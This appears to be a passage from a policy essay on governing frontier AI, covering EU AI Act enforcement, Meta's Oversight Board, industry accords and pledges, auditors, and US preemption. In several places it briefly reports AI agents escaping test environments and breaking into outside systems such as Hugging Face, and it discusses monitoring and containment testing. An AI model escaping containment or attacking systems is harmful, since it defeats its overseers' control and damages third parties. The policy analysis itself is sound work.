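The AI Act's record is much shorter. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers began. He represents AI developers in Europe and found the AI Office very cooperative before that date. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither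 published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request for some AI systems, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq describes the power over general-purpose models as stronger, since the Commission can require documents and then evaluate the model if they are inadequate. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff.

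Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office followed up on 6 November with questions about agents that had escaped from tests. No fine is publicly known.

It would be unfair to expect the AI Office to have issued a fine after four months. But if it takes as long as the DSA team did, counting from when the first large platforms had to comply, its first fine will come in about November 2028. Models may have changed a great deal by then, given how much they improved on AISI's hacking tests in eight months.

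The time an agency takes to issue fines is a poor measure of its speed if it can act sooner in other ways. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, has pointed out that the Commission can restrict a model's availability in extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance might hurt more than a penalty. An agency still needs good evidence before it takes a product away from millions of people, and it will probably have to defend the decision in court.

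### Build capacity now, regulate later?

Winter and Bullock think governments should prepare to regulate before they decide what to require. This approach, which they call "radical optionality", rests on four assumptions. AI could, within ten years, change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. AI's military uses mean it will eventually need some public oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

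If all four are true, strict rules written today could easily be wrong, but waiting for certainty would leave the government unable to act when it mattered. One of their examples is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency with the power to set the threshold could have updated it without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute.

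Winter and Bullock would therefore spend on staff, testing and the security of model weights. They would also protect whistleblowers, let agencies revise legal definitions, and have companies report confidentially to the government and publish less sensitive facts. They argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. This argument is too broad, since the same reasoning would support nearly any programme with a small chance of success, and a finance minister could not use it to choose between them. More money also can't produce experts who do not yet exist. The case for spending far more than the United States does now is strong enough without their argument.

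A sceptic could reply that capacity grows only when there is a law to enforce. Treasuries fund legal duties more readily than preparation, specialists may prefer an agency whose findings have consequences, and officials learn what to ask through practice. Hiring in Brussels supports this argument. AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people as its enforcement powers began, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* links 53 planned posts largely to a plan to centralise enforcement. The United States shows the risk of relying on preparation without a statute. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department some information every few months, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

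Britain built AISI with no frontier law to enforce, so a state can create such a body without one. The American CAISI also lacks a law but has stayed small, which suggests that a government's interest matters at least as much as a statute. The EU's AI Office has had a law since 2024 and still struggled to recruit, so a law that creates posts doesn't ensure they are filled.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because several of Winter and Bullock's measures would themselves be laws. A duty to report incidents and to allow the state access to models before release would give an agency something to enforce, while leaving open the harder question of which models are too dangerous to release. Their essay appeared in April 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and before most of the other incidents came to light. Since then, the case for compulsory reporting and access has become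 much stronger, and waiting for clearer evidence harder to defend.

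## Can company rules and private oversight boards take the place of law?

A government with too few experts could leave some of the oversight to developers, or to outside bodies that developers set up and pay for. This private governance needs no legislation, so it can start quickly. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example for platform content, and several of its members now want AI developers to set up something similar.

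### How the Oversight Board works

Facebook (now Meta) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while facing criticism over the misuse of users' personal data and its part in the violence against the Rohingya. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Oversight Board (2026) says it now consists of 20 experts from around the world.

A case starts when a user appeals against Meta's decision on a post, or when Meta refers a decision it finds difficult. The board's members first ask whether Meta applied its own rules correctly, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law. Meta has promised to carry out their decisions to remove or restore a post. They can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must answer these recommendations in public but doesn't have to accept them.

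In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board told the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026), a podcast with the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Kate Klonick, Kenji Yoshino, who sits on the Board, recalled that members worried Hun Sen might block Facebook or shut down the country's internet. Meta took the video down anyway but rejected the Board's advice to suspend his account.

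Yoshino nevertheless thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, many of which correct obvious mistakes. During Iran's protests of 2022, for example, the Board argued that a slogan often translated as "death to Khamenei" meant "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. The protests may explain some of that rise.

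By its own count, the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Its five-year report claims that Meta has "implemented" 75 per cent of the recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) is more careful, putting the figure at roughly 75 per cent "either whole or in part". Both figures count a clearer notice to users the same as a reform that Meta would find expensive. Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI-generated content (Engadget, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still did not publish adequate measures of how well it enforces its election rules, which the Board had sought after Brazil's 2022 election (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*).

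Meta has also made some of its largest decisions without the Board. At the start of 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the Board had no say in these changes, and that a coalition of campaigners and fact-checkers wanted its members to resign. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes written by users in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. The Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement, but Meta is free to ignore this advice.

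### Why no other company joined

The Board's founders hoped other platforms would use it or copy it, but none has. Yoshino approached contacts at several companies without success. He now thinks rivals saw the Board as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality and did not want to help Meta look good. They could also read the Board's published opinions for free. People at companies that had considered their own boards told Klonick they hadn't created them because their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's.

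The Board still depends on money from Meta, which has given it more than $280 million (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after a ruling it dislikes, but the trust does not oblige Meta to keep paying. In April, Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report that Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028. In May, Meta committed enough to keep it running through 2028. The Board would also like to work with AI companies, but that would require changes to its governing documents, and Meta has not moved forward with them.

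### The case for a board at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos, who is also a member of the Board, accept that AI needs legislation. But they argue that legislation will always be too slow to be enough by itself, and that the Board's experience offers principles for the oversight that must supplement it. They say an AI company's overseers should be independent of it and come from many parts of the world. The overseers should judge the company by standards it can't change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it committed to in advance, and should publish their decisions with reasons so that outsiders can criticise them.

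Yoshino and Lemos derive some minimum terms from these principles. The company should not be able to withdraw the body's funding. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for good cause. The company should have to respond publicly to all the body's decisions and know in advance which are binding. In October the Board put its case directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

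### A deleted post and a released model

When Meta wrongly deletes a post, the Board can have it restored. This is a fairly good remedy, although the user has lost some time and perhaps an audience, and one ruling can guide Meta's treatment of many similar posts. A chatbot's answers are harder to judge one at a time, because the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. A board could still treat one disputed answer as a test case and check how often the model repeats the mistake. This might work well for a chatbot that defames people or refuses reasonable political questions. The Board's first research outside social media was of this kind. It examined how leading models treat speech, as Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

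Releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government forced it to disable its newest models. But withdrawal does not recover data already stolen with the model's help, and nobody can recall published weights. Training a model can create risk even before release, because staff may use it internally or a thief may copy it.

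A board for frontier AI would therefore need to act before a release, and sometimes before training. It could not wait for an appeal, because people outside the company would not know there was anything to appeal. A founding member of Meta's Board accepts this in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), which calls for an oversight body with the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. Yoshino and Lemos also want oversight before a catastrophe, but they don't specify whether their body could block a release. If it could only advise on releases, its binding powers would not cover the decisions that matter most.

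A board would also find it harder to get and interpret the evidence. Anyone who knows the language and the context can form a view on a post, but judging a model release would require test results, security plans and logs, most of them secret, and members able to interpret them. Yoshino says that Meta's Board has only a "keyhole" view of the company, which may be enough for a dispute about a video. Publishing reasons would also be riskier, because an opinion that explained exactly how a model could break into a power station would help attackers. If the board redacted the opinion, the public would have to take more of it on trust.

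Human rights law is less useful here as well. Courts have spent decades deciding when a restriction on speech is justified, but a developer can't use those decisions to determine how much hacking ability is acceptable in a product. Yoshino and Lemos's proposal looks promising for what chatbots tell people but rather incomplete for dangerous abilities, though their insistence on independence applies to both.

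### Users' rights or control of the company

Klonick observes that AI developers have taken a different approach from Meta. Meta's Board borrowed the language of rights and courts, and it focuses on users who want to speak or be heard. AI developers talk about constitutions, trusts and boards of directors because they are mainly worried about humanity's safety. Yoshino thinks AI needs both approaches, since a right is worth little without an institution to protect it. Klonick would ask who enforces either one.

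A Facebook user can appeal to the Oversight Board, but someone defamed by a chatbot has no similar appeal to the AI company's directors. Those directors can, however, dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, which the Oversight Board can't do at Meta.

| Arrangement | What it is | Who can overrule the managers? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | A body that appoints company directors | The directors it appoints, who hold a majority | Little, since its governing agreement is not public |
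| Claude's constitution (Anthropic) and the Model Spec (OpenAI) | Statements of how the companies' models should behave | Nobody | The text, and how the models behave |
| Safety frameworks (most large developers) | Policies on testing for and containing dangerous abilities | Nobody under the policy itself, though some states can now fine a company for breaking it | The text and some test results |
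| White House accord (six companies) | A joint promise of controls and audits | Nobody | A one-page text |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the most formal power. Yoshino and Lemos call it "genuinely innovative", and they credit Anthropic with becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission. But they complain that the trust works in near-total secrecy, that trustees serve for only one year at a time, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. A trustee who needs reappointment every year may hesitate to oppose the company, though this depends on who reappoints them.

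OpenAI's history suggests that even a clear legal power can be hard to use. In November 2023 its directors, whose duty was to its non-profit mission, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

Claude's constitution and the Model Spec have a different weakness. They mainly set out how a product should behave, rather than limiting the people in power as a national constitution does, and the company that wrote each document can rewrite it. Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, has criticised Anthropic's constitution for lacking an enforcement mechanism and not recognising users' rights. Frazier reports that people who drafted such documents admit that a small group wrote them in a rather ad hoc way. Still, researchers can use a published text to check whether a model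 behaves as its developer intended.

Companies have also set up advisory groups. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) note that OpenAI's council on mental health gives non-binding advice and that all its members live in North America, apart from one Briton. They also recall that Elon Musk announced a diverse content council when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the company's existing council two months later.

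### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

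The promise covers training as well as release, which some of the laws described earlier don't clearly do. It might have helped at OpenAI in May, if the internal team had noticed the warning signs and the directors had acted on them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. The four commitments also don't mention publishing the auditors' findings, which Illinois law requires.

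A company that broke the accord would mainly risk its reputation. A regulator might be able to treat a false public claim about safety as deception of customers, but only if it knew the claim was false. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

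### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Companies can weaken their own safety rules, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed most of that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

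Kaplan's reasoning has some merit. If Anthropic paused and a competitor released an equally dangerous model the next month, the public would be little safer. But a promise to pause matters most when competition is fast, so a pledge that gives way to competition offers little protection. A statute would also bind the competitors within its reach, which makes his explanation a good argument for public law. Yoshino reaches a similar view, since he thinks only lawmakers can stop a race to the bottom.

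California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would not have kept the pledge in place, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the change.

Anthropic did show restraint two months later, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it evidently didn't need the old pledge to do that. But a hospital planning its defences cannot count on Anthropic or anyone else to make the same choice next time.

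Meta's record is better in one respect, because it has obeyed the Board's rulings for more than five years, even in the Hun Sen case. But each ruling concerned a particular piece of content, and Meta kept control of its broader policies. Private limits may last longest when they restrict the company least, though two companies are too few to prove it.

### Do private limits delay public law?

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026), a law student at Harvard, objects to private limits even when they are wise. His example is Anthropic, which got into a dispute with the US Department of Defense by refusing to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Gantt agrees with both restrictions but thinks elected representatives should have set them, because the public didn't elect Anthropic's leaders and can't remove them.

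He also thinks such limits could easily fail. A new chief executive could quietly revise the contract, and Anthropic filed in June to sell shares to the public, whose investors may object to principles that cost the company money. The company probably can't see how the military uses Claude on some classified systems. If it did discover a breach and went to court, judges would be very reluctant to interfere with a president's military operations.

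Gantt's most serious charge is that private limits reduce the pressure to pass laws. If the department had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, nobody would have protested and no legislator would have called a hearing. He contrasts this with the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and public anger led Congress to pass a surveillance law in 1978.

Calling the limits undemocratic seems overstated when a company only declines to sell something. Congress can still permit or ban both uses, and the department can look for another supplier. The charge is stronger if only two or three companies can supply what the government needs. The dropped pledge supports Gantt's point about brittleness. His claim about pressure for law has weaker support. The dispute attracted enormous attention, as he acknowledges, and the claim depends on what would have happened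 if the department had agreed.

Yoshino rejects a similar charge against the Oversight Board, saying he has seen no evidence that it shielded Meta from regulation or slowed the Digital Services Act. The dates support him, since the EU adopted that law two years after the Board took its first cases, and Britain passed the Online Safety Act a year later. Company rules can even provide a basis for legislation, as when California's legislature built SB 53 on frameworks that developers were already publishing. But Yoshino belongs to the Board he is defending, and we can't tell from the dates whether stricter laws would have passed without it. The Board also oversees only one company, so it gave legislators little reason to think that the industry had solved the problem.

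The White House accord is a better test of Gantt's claim. It covers most of the leading American developers, and Trump has presented it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm adds that a new federal task force will report on AI's risks within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. That deadline falls around the start of February 2027, when a new Congress will be sitting.

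Gantt's argument will be much stronger if former supporters of a frontier AI bill abandon it and cite the accord, or if companies use the accord to lobby against duties it already contains. Yoshino's will be much stronger if Congress turns the four commitments into law. If Congress passes nothing, that would prove little, because it often fails to pass technology bills and this administration might have opposed them anyway. Lobbying records and legislators' stated reasons would be better evidence than the timing.

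To show that private oversight can control a developer, we need evidence of decisions that went against the company's interests. Examples would be Anthropic's trust delaying a release, or OpenAI stopping a training run because an auditor criticized it. The companies could publish any such cases without waiting for a law.

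## Which institution should set and enforce the rules?

A law on frontier AI creates at least four jobs. Suppose it requires developers to keep their agents inside test environments. Someone must set the standard for adequate containment, and someone must test each developer's containment by trying to get an agent out. If a developer has neglected its duty, an official has to enforce the law, and a court or tribunal has to hear any appeal.

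Several institutions can share this work. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and punishes airlines that break them. Pilots may speak more freely to investigators who can't punish them, and the investigators can criticise the regulator's rules. Britain has half of this arrangement for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but no other body can act on a bad result, so AISI has to persuade a developer or a minister to act. The European Union divides the work more widely. Outside experts drafted the Code of Practice, the AI Office can examine models, the Commission imposes fines, and developers can challenge them in the EU's courts.

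An institution suited to any of these jobs understands the models, is independent of developers and party politics, acts before its findings go out of date, and answers to the public. These qualities can conflict. For example, high pay attracts experts, but the easiest source of the money is the industry, and relying on it could weaken the institution's independence.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability to the public |
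|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform regulator | Good on services, weaker on dangerous abilities | Good for Ofcom, weaker for the Commission | Slow so far | Indirect |
| Sector regulators | Good on uses in their own field | Varies | Fast where they already have powers | Indirect |
| New specialist agency | Good if it can recruit | Depends on its statute | Slow to build, then potentially fast | Indirect, through a minister or legislature |
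| State attorneys general and courts | Poor, though they can hire experts | Good | Slow | Direct for most attorneys general |
| Industry-funded body | Probably the best | Poor without strong safeguards | Probably fast | Weak |
| Private verifiers | Good, but in short supply | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Fast | Very weak |

### One regulator or two?

The European Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act, through separate teams. Having one regulator for both laws is useful for a product like ChatGPT, because the same model answers searches and might help someone break into a network. The Commission can decide which law covers a risk and avoid asking OpenAI for the same documents twice.

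The skills needed to regulate frontier AI and platform content overlap less than the products do. An official who knows how a platform should handle complaints may not be able to design a simulated company network for a model to attack. The head of a combined agency would also be tempted to move staff from frontier AI to content, because content scandals bring complaints and headlines every week, while the best result for a frontier team is that no incident happens. An agency that can both delay a model and police misinformation would have two ways to pressure a developer over its chatbot's political answers.

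Politicians lead the European Commission, and Thierry Breton's letter to Elon Musk showed how easily one of them can bring a platform law into a political argument. Ofcom is more independent of ministers and has some relevant experience from supervising the security of telecoms networks, but it would still need AISI's testers or its own.

Two regulators look better than one in the United States, where opponents could attack a combined body as a speech regulator. The case for two is weaker in Europe, because the Commission already does both jobs and its separate teams give it some of the same protection. Where two bodies share the work, the law should require them to exchange information, because otherwise each may assume that the other is examining ChatGPT.

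### Existing agencies or a new one

*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. That is sensible for many everyday uses. For example, a medicines regulator that assesses a program for finding tumours already knows how a missed tumour harms a patient.

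A frontier model is developed before it is put to any of these uses. If a dozen agencies each tested it for hacking ability, they would repeat the same work, and if none did, each could reasonably say that the job belonged to someone else. No sector regulator was responsible for checking how OpenAI contained its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Sector regulators can still do a lot to improve resilience, for example by requiring banks and hospitals to prepare for attacks by AI.

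In the United States, a specialist agency would probably grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Under the draft, CAISI would also oversee the largest developers, and licensed auditors would check them every six months (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

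*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests a smaller start, which Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models with a national office and confidentially disclose the computing power and data they used, the tests they ran, and what they knew about the models' abilities and risks. Developers would not have to meet any standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that someone may legally work, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. The office's staff would learn about the technology from these disclosures, and the office could grow into a fuller agency if the evidence justified one.

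This approach suits governments' limited current knowledge. But the power to suspend would turn a filing office into something close to a licensing authority, and legislators would have to specify when officials could use it. A developer that keeps a model to itself also has no customers to check the register, as was the case with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Attorneys general and judges

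State attorneys general already enforce the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Voters in 43 states elect theirs, which makes them the most directly accountable of the possible enforcers. They are used to suing large companies that mislead the public, and they can do it together. In 1998, 46 states settled with the biggest tobacco companies for more than $200 billion. But that settlement came after smokers had been dying for decades, and a frontier law is supposed to work faster.

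An attorney general's office can hire experts for a lawsuit, but it is better suited to enforcing duties that someone else has defined than to running a permanent testing laboratory. Courts have the same limits, but unlike AISI and CAISI, they can order a developer to hand over its records. Courts are also the natural place for appeals. If the Secretary of Commerce restricted a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could seek a fast hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

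### A regulator that the industry pays for

Google wants Congress to create a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include independent and industry representatives. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. Gondwe sees the attraction, because regulators can't oversee technology they don't understand, and FARO could pay competitive salaries to hire people who do.

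The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers, shows how a private body can regulate an industry under government oversight. Most firms that trade securities with the public have to join, and their fees pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

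American courts may require that control. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion can close a business and a private body should not make the final decision on that. If FARO could block a model's release, a developer could make a similar argument, so the supervising agency would need enough expertise to review the decision quickly.

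FINRA also supervises more than 3,000 firms and has little need to please any of them. FARO might depend on half a dozen, and it would come under immediate pressure if one of them threatened to fight its budget or keep its own engineers from helping. Gondwe also worries that Google wants FARO to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could let a company present its own release schedule as a national interest.

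Gondwe would give public-interest members a majority on FARO's board, make its funding compulsory and independently administered, publish audit summaries, and limit staff moves between FARO and the companies. These safeguards would help a lot. They would also make FARO much like Ofcom, a public body funded partly by fees from the companies it regulates. The main remaining difference would be pay, and Congress could address that by letting a public agency offer higher salaries.

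### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield's regulatory markets, which she developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, would have private regulators compete on price and method. The government sets an outcome that developers must achieve, for example that no more than one in 100,000 requests for help with a weapon succeeds. To get a licence, a private firm must show that its methods can achieve that outcome. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed firm and follow its rules. The government checks the firms' results and withdraws licences from those that fail. Hadfield wants to draw private money and invention into finding better ways to regulate.

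The scheme needs an outcome that officials can measure. They can count refused requests but not disasters that were avoided, so a firm with poor methods might look as good as a careful one for years.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer could submit to a private body authorised and overseen by the government, which would certify the developer if it met a heightened standard of care. In return, injured people could not sue the developer under tort law for what users did with its models. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, or claims over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which no user had asked for.

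The trade works better the more the protection is worth to the developer. In the earlier example, a developer worth $20 billion faced an expected cost of $0.2 billion from a possible $200 billion accident. If that accident came from a user's misuse and the certificate required the $0.5 billion precaution, the developer would refuse the certificate unless protection from other misuse claims was worth at least another $0.3 billion. Ball is mainly concerned with the gravest harms, but the threat of lawsuits is already weak for the very largest of them, so removing it is worth little to developers. The trade probably works better for frequent, medium-sized harms such as fraud. Even then, victims are worse off because they can sue only the user, who may be a criminal abroad.

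### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One, SB 813, creates a voluntary official status for "independent verification organizations". Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

The enacted law is much weaker than his proposal. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) has the state's Government Operations Agency write criteria for verifiers' technical staff, methods and independence. A verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed an identified standard doesn't give the developer immunity, but it is evidence "relevant to, but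 not conclusive of" the case.

From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will require auditors to join a public register before they sell an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and that the agency can remove offenders and refer them to the attorney general. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

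California has therefore started to regulate AI auditors but still needs to require frontier developers to have an audit. Illinois requires the audit but still needs rules for the auditors, whom it leaves largely unregulated.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and to open the register during 2027, well ahead of the deadlines in the laws. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

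The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, had opposed SB 813. It objected that the state was creating official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed verification, and that verifiers would not need minimum experience, outside accreditation or independent proof that their methods worked. The criticism is fair, since customers and judges may take official status as a sign of quality. The alliance also warned that companies might feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves in court, though supporters could see that as an advantage. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, nevertheless backed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

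### Who checks the verifiers?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But under both Californian laws, as in Illinois, a company can still choose and pay its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. Banks that sold mortgage securities could do the same with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless.

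There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when someone other than the company they audit chooses, pays and checks them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants then polluted less.

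A frontier law could copy this by having an agency assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's abilities, and because there are so few developers that losing one client could ruin a verifier. Random assignment would also reduce the competition that Hadfield and Ball hope will improve methods.

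Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without payment. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is necessary, but people who help write a standard tend to shape it so that their employer's methods satisfy it. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission and had the state itself develop minimum safety standards. The legislature removed both provisions in August, and the alliance welcomed the change.

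Verifiers could also weaken the state. If private firms hire most of the people who can test a frontier model, the agency that supervises those firms may not be able to tell which ones are competent. It would then depend on verifiers as it now depends on developers. Private verification can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but not to near zero, because the agency needs enough staff to repeat at least a sample of the tests itself.

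Verifiers seem most useful for testing. Officials whom voters can remove, at least indirectly, should set the standards and penalties, because doing so means deciding how much danger the public should accept.

### State law or federal law

Americans also disagree about whether states should have any of these jobs. Since 2025 Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by November House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.

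President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's frontier law took effect in January as planned.

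The Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop models, while leaving them free to regulate deployment and use. It would have displaced AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court, among other laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The same sponsors narrowed the ban in the FRONTIER Act, whose Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, roughly the subject the bill itself regulates.

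In November Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, was reworking it to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, and might proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Federal law would then be a floor that states could exceed, rather than a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours, which a ceiling would prevent.

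### The argument over preemption

Supporters of a ceiling want to spare developers a different law in every state. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who sponsored the bill, said that America should not fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". So far there are only three state frontier laws, and they are very similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that even the federal draft largely shares their definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk. The complaint would be more convincing if states began to require conflicting tests.

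Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed the June draft because states have acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on technology legislation. If states cannot go beyond the federal rules, any mistake in those rules also applies nationwide. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

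The argument for national rules is much stronger for catastrophic risk than for local consumer harms. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so California's rules would affect people in Ohio, who have no vote on them. Ohioans could lose access to a model if California blocked its release, or suffer a cyberattack if California were too lenient. Some tests also require classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that the federal government holds, and the country has too few specialists to staff a testing team in every state.

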